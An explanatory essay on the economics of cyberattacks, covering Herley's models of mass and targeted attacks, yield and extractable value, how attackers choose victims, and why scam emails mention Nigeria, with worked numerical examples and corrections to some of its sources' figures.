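# Economic models of targeted and mass cyberattacks, and how attackers divide their effort

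## Costs, gains and the two kinds of attack

Economists who study cyberattacks treat attackers like people in any other trade, who have costs and income and tend to drop work that loses money. They use models to try to explain who gets attacked, how much effort an attacker spends on each victim, and when one victim is worth months of work by a whole team. Much of the explanation depends on how much each additional victim costs the attacker. Some attacks, such as a fraudulent email sent to millions of people, cost almost nothing extra per victim. Others, such as a con built around the habits of one company's finance director, need new work each time.

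The literature began with criminals who steal from ordinary internet users, but the same calculations of costs and gains apply to much rarer targets. Among these are frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Their model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, are an obvious thing to steal because anyone who copies them can run the model.

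### The textbook attacker

Courses in computer security often begin with one defender and one attacker, usually called Alice and Mallory. Mallory has a list of attacks and tries each until one succeeds or the list runs out, so Alice is safe only if she blocks them all. Bruce Schneier, in *$3.2 Million Jewelry Store Theft*, gives a physical example: a group of California art thieves got past the alarms on houses' doors and windows by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw. Schneier adds that it matters whether a thief will accept any victim or has singled you out. Against the first kind, being a less attractive target than other people is generally enough.

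The textbook model leaves that question out, which becomes a serious problem when the model is applied to every internet user. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) supposes that there are two billion users and two million attackers, which would make cybercriminals about a third as common as software developers. Users would still outnumber attackers 1,000 to one. If each attacker spent a full week on each victim, together they would reach about 5% of users in a year. An attacker who never gives up, as the model assumes, could spend much longer than a week on one victim, so most users cannot have an attacker dedicated to them.

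The model is also a poor guide at that scale. If Alice must block everything, blocking nine attacks out of ten is worth no more than blocking none, and she has no reason to worry about one attack more than another. She can also never finish, because new attacks keep appearing. The model cannot explain why most people ignore most precautions and yet come to no regular harm. Textbooks soften it, usually by adding that protection should match the value of the thing protected. Herley objects that this leaves open when to drop the rule of blocking everything and what to use instead.

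### The profit condition

His own replacement starts from money. An attacker who wants to earn a living will keep up an attack only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average runs over failures as well as successes, and C includes the cost of finding victims and of turning whatever the attacker steals into cash.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, shows why the averaging matters. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, so learning a dog's name occasionally gets an attacker into an account. As an invented example, suppose learning each name takes $5 worth of time, and one name in 10,000 opens an account that yields $1,000. A successful attack viewed alone appears to make a profit of $995, but learning a million names would cost $5 million and bring in $100,000.

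The condition rules out no attacks if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero. Every attack is then worth trying, and Alice, facing the textbook attacker again, can neglect no defence. Gains are clearly finite. Herley argues that costs are not zero either, even though software does so much of the work. If attacks were free, they would hit everyone continuously, and there would be far more spam than there is. Scripts need servers and upkeep, and a script that found dozens of victims today won't necessarily find dozens more tomorrow. He concludes that cost is the main limit on attackers, which is persuasive for criminals but less so for some of the others.

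### How cost grows with the number of victims

Herley sorts attacks by what happens to total cost when the number of victims, N, doubles. In a scalable attack, or mass attack,

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

so that twice the victims cost far less than twice the money. Phishing, the fake email from your bank, is the everyday example. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report on a talk by Herley, notes that once the infrastructure is running, ten million phishing emails cost hardly more than five million. In a targeted attack cost grows in proportion:

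C(N) ∝ N

Guessing passwords from pets' names is a targeted attack, because the attacker has to learn the name of each victim's pet separately. The same is true of any other attack that can't be fully automated, so most types of attack are targeted, even though people see mass attacks every day.

Many real attacks mix the two. The "Nigerian prince" scam starts with spam, then moves to patient one-to-one persuasion of whoever replied. A simple model of the cost of a mixed attack on N victims is C(N) = C₀ + aN, where C₀ is the set-up cost and a is the cost per victim. If C₀ is $2,000 and each email costs a thousandth of a cent, five million emails cost $2,050 and ten million cost $2,100. At one cent per email, the same two mailings cost $52,000 and $102,000, so doubling the number of emails nearly doubles the total cost.

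Herley goes further, writing that any linear component makes the scalable condition impossible to meet. Strictly, that holds only once N is large enough for aN to matter beside C₀ (around 200 million emails in the cheap version above). Even so, a defence that adds a tiny cost per victim can push a mass attack out of the scalable class. One old proposal is a small charge for sending email. Another is address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where a program sits in memory so that an attacker cannot rely on the same address on every machine.

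For attacks on software, much of C₀ is the cost of finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe that breaking an application with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than breaking one with ten million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. This gives attackers a reason to target the most widely used software.

### Getting in and getting paid

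The gain side needs splitting as well. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, writes the attacker's reward as

R(N) = N × Y × V

Here Y is the yield, the share of attacked victims from whom the attacker gains something, and V is the extractable value, the average amount he can extract from each of them. Mass attacks can have tiny yields. The paper cites a measured yield for pharmacy spam of 8 × 10⁻⁸, or eight buyers per hundred million emails, and a documented campaign of 350 million emails that brought in about $2,800. At that yield, the campaign found 28 buyers, worth about $100 each. It earned about $8 per million emails, so the spammer loses money if sending a million emails costs more than that. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so he needs a higher Y or V to make up the difference.

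V can be far smaller than the victim's loss. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley describes how attackers spent several hours getting into the Twitter and iTunes accounts of Mat Honan, a *Wired* journalist, and wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he had been lucky, because they might have gone on to his bank. Herley thinks this is almost certainly wrong. The damage to Honan was severe, but anyone trying to make money from that access would probably have been disappointed.

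A thief who has a bank password still has to get the money out. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so the thief needs money mules, who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible one. A mule can be used only once or twice before payments start to bounce. The number of mules thieves can recruit, rather than the number of passwords they can steal, therefore limits the size of the business, and by anecdotal accounts stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

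A recent simulation gives a similar result. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models scammers who face automated decoys posing as victims, starting from a baseline of 1,000 contacts a day and 50 mule accounts. Raising the number of contacts up to eightfold, or cutting the cost of each message to as little as an eighth, changed the pace of the campaign, but the supply of mules remained the limit. The model assumes a fixed pool of mules, so the result illustrates the bottleneck but does not measure it.

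Herley's figures come from a period when stolen access was hard to sell profitably. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. He mentioned ransomware, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment for the key, only in passing. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues were treating it as an obviously popular choice. Ransomware avoids much of the resale problem because the attacker sells access back to the victim, the one person certain to value the files. For mass attacks of this kind, the gap between the victim's loss and V is therefore narrower than Herley's examples suggest.

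### Thieves in series and in parallel

In 2003, some years before Herley's work, Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith asked in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* what a criminal would pay for a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it) in a program that many organisations use. They built on Gary Becker's economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction.

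Their serial thief uses the flaw on one victim after another and has time to survey what each of them holds. Every theft risks giving the flaw away. If all victims are alike, the flaw is worth

E = (pV − qf) / r

to him, where p is the chance that a theft succeeds, V the loot, q the chance of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, and r the chance that a theft exposes the flaw and leads to a patch. The top line is the expected profit on one theft, and 1/r is the number of thefts he can expect to fit in before the patch arrives. Say he succeeds half the time, takes $10,000 when he does, and runs a 0.1% risk of a punishment equivalent to $500,000. Each theft is then worth $4,500. With r at 1% he expects 100 thefts, and the flaw is worth $450,000. If defenders get r up to 2%, perhaps by sharing what they learn from each break-in, its value falls to $225,000, although no single victim has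 become harder to rob.

The parallel thief automates the attack and hits as many victims as he can before anyone writes a patch. In exchange for speed, he cannot search each victim's files for the most valuable loot, he has to assume that all victims have similar defences, and his many break-ins are hard to hide. Schechter and Smith also assume that one slip can lose him all the loot, so each additional victim puts everything at risk. If every victim holds the same loot and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing it all, he does best to stop at about 500 victims, with roughly an even chance of getting away with it. The number of victims worth attacking can thus be limited even when attacking another costs nothing.

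These two thieves resemble Herley's targeted and mass attackers but don't match them exactly. Both spread the price of one flaw over many victims, and the equations leave out the labor cost of the hours the serial thief spends on each victim. He is stopped by exposure, whereas in Herley's model he would be stopped by labor costs.

### A formal definition for protocols

In *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) think Herley's two classes are too coarse to describe scalability. They study cryptographic protocols such as electronic voting, and they invert his function to give the number of victims for a given cost. They measure cost in calls to an oracle, an imaginary device that breaks any one security assumption on demand, for instance by recovering a private key. S(k) is then the number of inputs, out of a total of I, that an attacker can read or alter after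 k calls.

| System | After one call | After more calls |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority (one body vouches for everyone's keys) | All users | All users |
| Web of trust (users vouch for one another) | About 2.4% of users | Rises roughly like a logarithm |
| Bingo Voting (an electronic voting scheme) | One vote | One more vote per call |
| Reading a secret split over ten servers, any five of which can restore it | Nothing | Nothing until the fifth call, then all of it |

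The first and last rows show what the definition adds. In both, an attacker who gets anything gets everything, so Herley's inequality would call both attacks scalable. But the effort needed to get anything differs by a factor of five, which a defender choosing between designs would want to know. S(k) does not show whether an attack is profitable. Hetzel and colleagues do not estimate what an oracle call would cost in reality, and they count affected inputs without considering what each is worth.

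### Attackers who do not want money

Herley sets aside attackers with other motives. Many of them need nothing beyond access; someone who wants to deface a website has succeeded once the page changes. The profit condition can still cover these attackers if "gain" means the most they would give up for the result. An intelligence service might want a ministry's correspondence or a foothold to keep for a later conflict, and an activist might want publicity. Schechter and Smith mention business rivals, who profit from the victim's losses and care little about reusing an attack elsewhere, and terrorists, who value the damage whether or not they steal anything. Resale can also stop being a difficulty, as when a government copies a set of model weights and needs no buyer because it can run the model itself.

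A large enough V can explain any attack after the event, so this reading is useful only where V can be estimated independently, for example from a budget or from what the attacker would have to spend to get the same thing legally.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability: From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a profit-maximiser who spreads his attacks over soft targets, a state preparing for disruption that is nearly insensitive to cost, and a pure disruptor. High costs steer the profit-maximiser away from the best-defended systems but do little to deter the state. Such a state comes close to the textbook Mallory for the targets it chooses, but it has too few skilled people to attack everyone this way. The paper also warns against reading too much into past incidents, because most were carried out by criminals whose incentives led them to other targets.

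## Why mass attacks beat targeted ones for most victims

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010), the source of the reward formula R = N × Y × V, compares what a mass attacker, Carl, and a targeted attacker, Klara, gain from spending the same amount. Herley concludes that Klara can't afford to attack most people, which would explain why so many careless users escape targeted attacks.

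### The condition Klara has to meet

Both attackers' rewards grow in proportion to the number of people they attack. Klara's costs do too, so doubling her victims doubles her profit. Carl's costs barely rise, so doubling his mailing more than doubles his profit. In the earlier example, five million emails cost $2,050 and ten million cost $2,100. If every five million bring in $3,000, his profit rises from $950 to $3,900. In the talk that Threatpost covered, Herley said that with costs like these "you attack everyone as often as possible."

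Now give Carl and Klara the same budget. Write s for Carl's scalable attack and n for Klara's non-scalable one, so that the money buys him Nₛ victims and her Nₙ. Klara matches his reward if

Nₙ × Yₙ × Vₙ ≥ Nₛ × Yₛ × Vₛ

Dividing both sides by Nₙ × Yₛ × Vₛ gives

(Yₙ / Yₛ) × (Vₙ / Vₛ) ≥ Nₛ / Nₙ

The right-hand side is Carl's advantage in reach. The left-hand side shows the two ways Klara can make up for it, by succeeding more often or by picking victims who are worth more. If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people and her victims are worth 1,000 times as much as his, she needs ten times his yield.

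### 350 million emails or 386 people

Herley estimates the reach ratio from the pharmacy-spam campaign in which 350 million emails earned about $2,800. He assumes that Carl broke even, so the mailing also cost $2,800. If Klara has the same budget and spends one hour of minimum-wage work (about $7.25) on each victim, she can attack 386 people. Carl reaches about 907,000 times as many.

When costs are proportional to numbers, the reach ratio is Klara's cost per victim divided by Carl's, here $7.25 divided by $0.000008, or about 900,000. The ratio falls to about 90,000 if the mailing really cost $28,000, ten times what it earned, and rises to about nine million if it cost $280. If Klara spent only ten minutes on each victim, the original ratio would fall to about 150,000. But someone who can research strangers and con them out of money probably expects more than the minimum wage, which would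 raise the ratio. The figure of 900,000 is therefore rough, but any plausible correction leaves a very large gap.

### Why a better yield is rarely enough

If Klara's victims are worth no more than Carl's, the value terms cancel, and she needs a yield about 907,000 times as high as his.

Herley's evidence on what personal attention can achieve comes from *Social Phishing*, which describes an experiment Jagatic and colleagues ran on Indiana University students in 2005. They sent harmless phishing emails that led to a site asking for the student's university password. Of the students who got the email from an invented stranger with a university address, 16% entered a valid password, compared with 72% of those who got it from what looked like a friend. Hoffman (2007), a blogger who had read the paper, gives the counts as 15 of 94 and 349 of 487.

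In the experiment, personalising the message multiplied the yield by 4.5, but Klara, the targeted attacker, would need a factor of 907,000 to match Carl, the mass attacker. With equal budgets and the experiment's yields, Carl would collect 56 million passwords and Klara 278.

No real spammer collects 56 million passwords from one mailing. The researchers chose students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, and they suspected that the university address made even the stranger's message more convincing. They mention a survey in which only 3% of people admitted to giving up information to phishers. Against that baseline, the friend's message would be 24 times as effective, which is still far too small an advantage for targeted attacks to match mass ones.

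The yields that Herley cites for real spam are much lower, however, and they leave Klara more room than the student experiment suggests:

| Carl's attack | Carl's yield | His successes from 350 million emails | Yield Klara needs from 386 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 28 | 7.3% |
| Greeting-card spam that infects computers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,330 | 345% (impossible) |
| Phishing at the students' 16% | 0.16 | 56 million | Impossible |

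Klara can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so once Carl's yield is above about one in 900,000, a higher yield alone cannot make her competitive with him. Below that, it might. To match the pharmacy spammer, she must sell to one in 14 of the people she spends an hour on, which may be achievable. Herley concedes that this is possible when yields are as low as Carl's, though he thinks it would be hard. The factor of 4.5 can't settle the matter on its own, because it compares two versions of one email and is little guide to what an hour of conversation could do. Herley therefore needs a further argument about prices, which comes below.

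### How much Carl can spend on each email

Carl could also try to personalise his emails. If doing so raises his yield from Yₛ to Yₛ′, it pays only when

extra cost per email < (Yₛ′ − Yₛ) × Vₛ

The attacker's generic emails earn an average of $2,800 / 350 million = $0.000008 each. If personalising them multiplies that by 4.5, each earns $0.000036, so he can spend at most $0.000028 more per email. Slides on Herley's paper give the limit as $0.00002, apparently because someone dropped the last digit. At the minimum wage, $0.000028 buys 14 milliseconds of work. Nobody can look up a stranger's friends in that time, so a scalable attack has to be entirely automated.

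Automated attacks can still be personal. Jagatic and colleagues wrote scripts that crawled social networking sites and quickly built a database of tens of thousands of relationships. Adding another student to the list of those targeted took almost no extra effort, so the attack was scalable by Herley's definition.

That makes things worse for Klara, because if Carl can get a 72% yield with a script, her yield can be at most 1.4 times his, even if every one of her attacks succeeds. It therefore matters how much of Klara's work a script can do. AI that tailors messages at low cost would let Carl automate more of it.

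### Concentrated value

The other way for Klara to catch up is to find victims who are worth more. If she can see a list of everybody ranked from most to least extractable value, she attacks the first 386 people, and Vₙ is their average extractable value.

How much the attacker gains depends on how concentrated value is. If everyone is worth the same, the list is useless to her. She gains most when value follows a power law, falling as a fixed power of a person's rank, so that a few people hold a great deal and almost everyone else holds little. The table shows results for three invented populations of 350 million people.

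| How value is spread | Share held by the top 386 | Vₙ / Vₛ | Yield ratio Klara needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is worth the same | 0.0001% | 1 | 907,000 |
| Power law: person 1,000 is worth a hundredth of person 1 | 0.9% | 8,300 | 109 |
| Steeper power law: person 1,000 is worth a thousandth of person 1 | 32% | 293,000 | 3.1 |

The 4.5-fold improvement that was hopeless in the first population is enough in the last one.

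The last column makes Klara's prospects look better than they are, because it assumes she spends only one hour on each victim. If the average person is worth $100, the top 386 people in the steepest population are worth $29 million each, and someone on the minimum wage is unlikely to get that much from any of them with an hour's work. People with that much to lose generally protect it better. A fuller model has to make the effort needed for a successful attack rise with the value of the target.

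Herley thinks that real distributions favour Klara. He uses a rule that about √N of the N scientists in a discipline write half its papers, so 100 people would account for half the output of a field of 10,000. He expects wealth and fame to be similarly lopsided. The few companies that hold frontier AI models may be an even more extreme case, since hardly anyone else has anything comparable to steal.

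But concentration also makes most people poor targets. Herley states that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, and infers that Klara should ignore nearly everyone, because a victim of below-average value lowers her average.

The 2% figure looks too low. Under an 80–20 power law, in which a fifth of people hold four-fifths of the wealth, about 10% of people have above-average wealth. For only 1.8% to be above average under a power law, the richest 1% would have to own about 91% of the wealth, far more than they own in the United States.

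I don't think the error damages the argument much, because victims only slightly above average are no use to Klara. With a yield 4.5 times Carl's, she needs victims worth about 200,000 times the average. In the table's middle population, the most valuable person is worth only about 166,000 times the average, so nobody qualifies. The group worth her time is much smaller than 2%, whichever figure for above-average wealth is right.

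### Visible value

Concentration helps Klara only if she can tell who the valuable people are. If she can't, the best she can do is pick at random. Her victims are then worth the average, and she again needs 907,000 times Carl's yield.

Partial knowledge helps Klara much less than full knowledge. In the steepest population, if only one name in 100 on her list belongs to the top 386 and the rest are average, her value ratio drops from 293,000 to about 2,900, and the yield ratio she needs rises from 3.1 to about 310. She could check each name more carefully, but that costs money too. According to Threatpost, Herley likewise said that an attacker targeting a company often has little idea whether a system holds anything he can sell, and that finding out takes a lot of work.

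Wealth and fame are at least partly public, but the contents of a laptop usually aren't, and a rich person may keep nothing on it that a thief could use. Klara also needs to know about more than wealth. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the attacker's problem as separating people who will yield something from people who will yield nothing, and a gullible person of modest means may be a better prospect than a suspicious millionaire.

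Without visibility, the model no longer predicts that targeted attacks will fall on the most valuable victims. It predicts even more strongly that Klara will never attack most people, because she has lost her best way of competing with Carl.

### How mass attacks push prices down

In the pharmacy example, Klara has a chance if she can sell to one person in 14. Herley doubts that she could live on this, because Carl lowers the value of whatever he steals.

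A successful mass attack produces stolen goods in bulk. If money mules are the bottleneck, each extra bank password is worth less. Infected computers also lose value when large botnets are common. Mass attacks are easy to notice, as Herley points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, so they attract competitors as well as defenders. He cites a market where infected computers in developed countries sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. Klara would lose about $7 on each ordinary computer she spent an hour breaking into and sold there, even if every attempt succeeded.

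Carl's income per victim falls too, but unlike Klara, he can send more emails at little extra cost. At $100 per victim, Klara needs a yield of 7.3% to cover the cost of her hour. At $50 she needs 14.5%, and below $7.25 no yield is high enough. Herley compares her to a corner shop facing a chain store. Just as the shop can sell something the chain doesn't stock, Klara can go after assets that Carl can't take in bulk.

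The evidence for falling prices is weaker than the argument for them. Herley had signs that infected computers were getting cheaper and that thieves held more stolen passwords than they could use, but he wrote only that the value of email accounts had probably declined. The argument also depends on stolen goods being interchangeable. It works poorly for ransomware, because a company's locked files are no less valuable to it when a thousand other companies' files are locked too.

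### Unequal budgets

Herley gives Carl and Klara equal budgets to make their returns comparable. With ten times the budget, Klara could attack ten times as many people, but she would earn no more per dollar.

The size of the shared budget matters more, because Carl has to pay for his set-up before he can send anything. At the earlier prices, the set-up cost $2,000, so with $1,000 each, Klara reaches 137 people and Carl reaches nobody. With $2,050 each, he reaches about 18,000 times as many people as she does, and another $50 each nearly doubles that ratio. Mass attacks therefore suit people who can buy or rent the infrastructure, and an attacker with little money may do better working by hand.

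It's also unclear why Klara must match Carl at all. She makes a profit whenever

Yₙ × Vₙ > cₙ

where cₙ is her cost per victim, however much Carl is making. Threatpost reports Herley's answer, which is that if she can't match the return on mass attacks she should change tactics. That assumes she is able to. Running a botnet takes different skills from charming a stranger, and if every Klara became a Carl, returns on mass attacks would fall further.

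If Klara only has to cover her own costs, the threshold is much lower. With a yield of 72% and a cost of $7.25, anyone worth more than about $10 is a profitable victim. If her time costs $100 an hour, the threshold is about $139. Most people are then safe from her only if she can extract less than that from them. Prices when Herley was writing suggest that she couldn't get much. An infected computer sold for cents, and the password to an account holding $1,000 sold for less than $10, or under a penny per dollar of balance.

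So the conclusion that ordinary users weren't worth an hour's work still holds if budgets are unequal, but it now depends on those low prices. Carl's reach matters little, except where competition from him keeps the prices low.

### Newer data

The reach condition still holds because it is algebra, but the numbers Herley put into it go out of date. In his model, Carl, the mass attacker, takes a little from ordinary people, while Klara, the targeted attacker, looks for the few who are worth a lot. Some later mass attacks don't fit this division.

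In its 2025 campaign, the extortion group Clop exploited a flaw in Cleo's file-transfer software. GuidePoint Security's *The Economics of Clop's Zero Day Campaigns* counts over 350 organisations named on the group's leak site that year and nine confirmed payments totalling $12.4 million. In Herley's terms, N (the number of victims named) is about 350, Y (the share that paid) is 2.6% and V (the average payment) is about $1.4 million. The average reward per named victim was roughly $35,000, compared with $0.000008 per email for the pharmacy spammer.

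Clop used one flaw against many victims, as Carl would, but the victims were the kind that Klara is supposed to need. The group didn't have to research each organisation's wealth, because the software it attacked was used by organisations with data worth moving. The figures are uncertain, since some victims may have paid without anyone confirming it. Bargaining with each victim also takes work that a script may not be able to do. GuidePoint Security notes that the group had earned more from fewer victims in its previous campaign.

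If Carl can reach valuable victims, Vₛ rises, and Klara has to do even better to match him. The Clop case therefore strengthens Herley's claim that mass attacks are hard to compete with, but weakens his suggestion that Klara can escape the competition by moving to richer targets, at least when those targets all run the same software.

His broader conclusion about ordinary users held up for longer. Grooten (2015), in *Research paper profiles victims of targeted attacks*, noted that most attacks on the internet aren't targeted, though they can still do a lot of harm. A decade later, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* still described attackers as able to attack a few victims in depth or many with little effort on each, but almost never many in depth, so the average person didn't need to worry about a targeted attack. The paper limited this description to "today", which matters because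 the $7.25 that Klara spends on each victim pays for an hour of human work, and language models can already do some of that work for less.

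## How attackers find victims worth the effort

Klara, the targeted attacker, can make a living if she spends her time on the right people, but she can't easily tell who they are. A viable target must be both vulnerable to the attack and lucrative enough to cover its cost, so wealth alone isn't enough. Herley points out that everyone knows who is on the *Forbes* list of the richest people, but attacking them isn't a reliable way to make money.

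*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* treats the choice of victims as a classification problem, much like screening for a rare disease. The attacker decides whom to attack from what he can easily observe, such as a person's address, job or employer. He can make two kinds of error: wasting effort on people who yield nothing, and passing over people who would have paid.

### How good the signs have to be

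Suppose that a share d of a population of N people is viable. The attacker's method of sorting picks out a share tp of the viable people (the true positive rate) and a share fp of everyone else (the false positive rate). He therefore attacks d × tp × N viable people and (1 − d) × fp × N others. If he needs at least a share T of his attacks to succeed, then

d·tp / (d·tp + (1 − d)·fp) ≥ T

which rearranges to

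tp / fp ≥ [T / (1 − T)] × [(1 − d) / d]

When T and d are both small, this is very nearly

tp / fp ≥ T / d

So the signs he goes by must be at least T/d times as common among viable people as among the rest.

If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 has to succeed, T/d is 500 (the exact formula gives 526), which is hard to achieve. Herley compares it with medical tests, which researchers have had decades and millions of cases to improve. Mammograms detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. For decisions to remove an appendix, the ratio is 7.8.

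T depends on how much an attack costs and how much a success brings in. If each attempt costs $100 and each success brings in $2,000, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 20 succeeds. Someone with little money may need better odds. If a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, one success in 1,000 is enough to break even. But at $20 an attempt, an attacker with $10,000 can afford only 500 attempts and has about a 61% chance of going broke before finding a victim. Herley therefore expects attackers to be much choosier than they need to be to profit on average. At a density of one in 10,000, insisting on one success in 20 instead of one in 1,000 raises the required ratio from 10 to 500.

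### A near-certainty at the wrong density

Herley uses a hypothetical example to show how much density matters. If one person in 100 is viable, a person who shows certain signs has a 90% chance of being viable. If only one in 100,000 is viable, he writes, the same signs give a chance of 0.09%.

The correct figure is about 0.9%, about ten times his. He scaled the 90% down in proportion to the density, a shortcut that works when all the probabilities are small but fails when one is close to 100%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds that a person is viable by how much more common the evidence is among viable people than among others. At the first density, the odds for a random person are 1 to 99, so raising them to 9 to 1, a 90% chance, takes signs that are 9 × 99 = 891 times as common among viable people. At the second density, the odds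 start at 1 to 99,999, and the same signs raise them to 891 to 99,999, a 0.88% chance.

His conclusion still holds. Signs that were right nine times in ten are now wrong 112 times out of 113, although nothing about the signs or the victims has changed. A huge online population is also less help to a targeted attacker than it seems. Two billion users may include 20,000 ideal victims, but the difficulty of finding them depends on how rare they are, and they make up only one in 100,000 users.

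### Reading the condition off a curve

Most attackers can choose how selective to be. An attacker might score everybody and attack everyone above some cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the false positive rate (fp) along the bottom and the true positive rate (tp) up the side for every possible cut-off. A very high cut-off puts him near the bottom-left corner, where he attacks almost nobody. As he lowers it, he moves towards the top-right corner, where he attacks everyone. The curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest scorers are the best prospects, and then flattens. If his scores were no better than chance, the curve would be a straight diagonal.

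The condition can be drawn as a line from the bottom-left corner with slope T/d. The attacker gets enough successes only where the curve is on or above that line. With a slope of 500, the line is almost vertical, which leaves only a short stretch of the curve near the corner, where he misses most of the people who would have paid.

The length of the stretch depends on how well the attacker sorts people. One measure of his sorting is the chance that he scores a random viable person above a random non-viable one. The table shows the largest share of viable people he can attack while still succeeding at least one time in 20, if scores follow the bell curves that Herley uses.

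| Chance of ranking a viable person higher | Share attacked if 1 in 10,000 is viable | Share attacked if 1 in 100,000 is viable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 60% | 28% |

In a population of 200 million, the attacker in the top row finds about 250 victims at the higher density. At the lower density he probably finds none, even though 2,000 people would have paid him. When density falls tenfold, the number of victims an attacker finds always falls by more than tenfold, and the drop is largest for attackers who sort badly.

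These are upper limits. An attacker who wants the most profit stops earlier, when the next people in his ranking would only just repay the cost of attacking them. Herley calculates that an attacker who sorts with 90% accuracy and nets nine times his cost from each success does best by attacking 82% of viable people when one person in ten is viable, and 34% when one in 100 is. A tenfold drop in the share of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

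An attacker has to learn what victims look like from those he has already found. He soon has plenty of examples if victims are common, but if they are rare he needs a very good classifier to find any, and can't build one until he has found a lot. Rivals are unlikely to share their results with him. Overconfidence also costs him money. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker thinks victims are ten times as common as they are, expects five times the true gain, and believes he ranks people correctly 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%. He earns about 1/7,000 of what he planned.

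The bell curves are a convenient assumption, and nobody knows the shape of a real attacker's curve. The T/d condition holds without this assumption, but the percentages in the table depend on it.

### Attacking a crowd

An attacker can avoid the sorting problem by attacking everybody. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley explain why this often fails too. If he tries one method on N people, his profit is

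(1 − S) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C(N)

where pᵢ is the chance that person i succumbs, Gᵢ is the gain from that person, and S is the chance that someone else, such as the victim's bank, stops the fraud. Security people often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. Here, though, the attacker's income depends on a sum over everyone he attacks, so it falls whenever enough people take precautions, even if others take none.

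Their main example is again the dog's name used as a password. A survey found that 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% of people lose their savings each year. Suppose 1% of users protect their bank account with their dog's name, and a script can discover the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the trick opens one account in a million. Every attacker who tries it will get into the same accounts, so 100 attackers would have to share the proceeds.

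If the account holds $100, the trick earns an average of a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 attackers share that, each earns a ten-thousandth of a cent, which is about an eighth of what the pharmacy spammer earned per email, and looking up a dog's name surely costs more than sending an email.

Using a stolen password to get into a more valuable account has the same problem. An attacker with 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords might hope that some of them also open bank accounts. If 1% of the owners reuse the password at their bank and 1% have a bank username that a script can work out, the attacker has about a one in ten chance of opening a single account.

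Careless people therefore benefit from other people's caution. If everybody else chose strong passwords, guessing would no longer be profitable, and the one person still using "abcdefg" would be safer. Even if everyone is careless, they are safer when they are careless in different ways. Herley calculates that, with the ROC curve from the previous example, the share of viable victims worth attacking drops from 34% to about 2% when they are divided among 20 different tricks instead of all falling for the same one.

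Careless people get a free ride only while finding them costs attackers more than they are worth, so that would end if AI could identify them cheaply. They are also less protected when many of them make the same mistake. The ten most common passwords in one leaked collection covered about 2% of accounts, and an automated attack with that success rate can be profitable even if each account yields little.

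Other people's security doesn't protect someone from an attacker who wants them in particular, because he looks for whatever that person has left open. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* says he chooses the method with the highest chance of success per dollar, which isn't quite right, because that method may not earn the most. For a $1,000 prize, the rule favors a $1 method that works one time in ten, which nets $99 on average, over a $100 method that works nine times in ten and nets $800. Whether he follows that rule or maximizes profit, the victim's security again depends on its weakest link.

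### Fraudsters who say they are from Nigeria

Many attackers combine mass and targeted attacks. They start with a low-effort attack that reaches everyone, then use the responses to decide which people are worth an attacker's time.

In the Nigerian prince scam, most of the fraudster's effort goes into long correspondence with people who reply. Those who back out before paying waste that effort. They are false positives, in classification terms, and he limits their number mainly through the wording of the first email.

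Herley uses this to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria when the sender could name any country. On a website that collected scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. By 2011, Google was suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed in the country's name. Herley argues that the fraudster gains from this, because anyone who has heard of the scam, searches for it or asks a sensible relative will drop out before the fraudster spends any effort on them. Those who still reply are the most gullible, and the fraudster could not have identified them in advance.

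A worse email can earn an attacker more. In a hypothetical campaign, ten million people get the email, 100 of them would eventually pay $2,000 each, and corresponding with each person who replies costs the attacker $20.

| | Plausible email | Outlandish email |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 80 | 50 |
| Others who reply | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Income | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of correspondence | $201,600 | $21,000 |
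| Profit before mailing costs | −$41,600 | $79,000 |

One reply in 100 has to end in payment, and one person in 100,000 is viable, so viable people must be about 1,000 times as likely as others to reply (T/d = 1,000). They are 800 times as likely to answer the plausible email and 5,000 times as likely to answer the outlandish one, so only the outlandish email meets this threshold.

Herley didn't test his explanation by sending out two versions of an email and comparing the replies. The emails on the website may also be unrepresentative, since people are more likely to report the ones they recognise as scams. Fraudsters might just copy a script that has worked for others. That would be compatible with his account, because a profitable script can stay in use even if nobody who uses it knows why it works.

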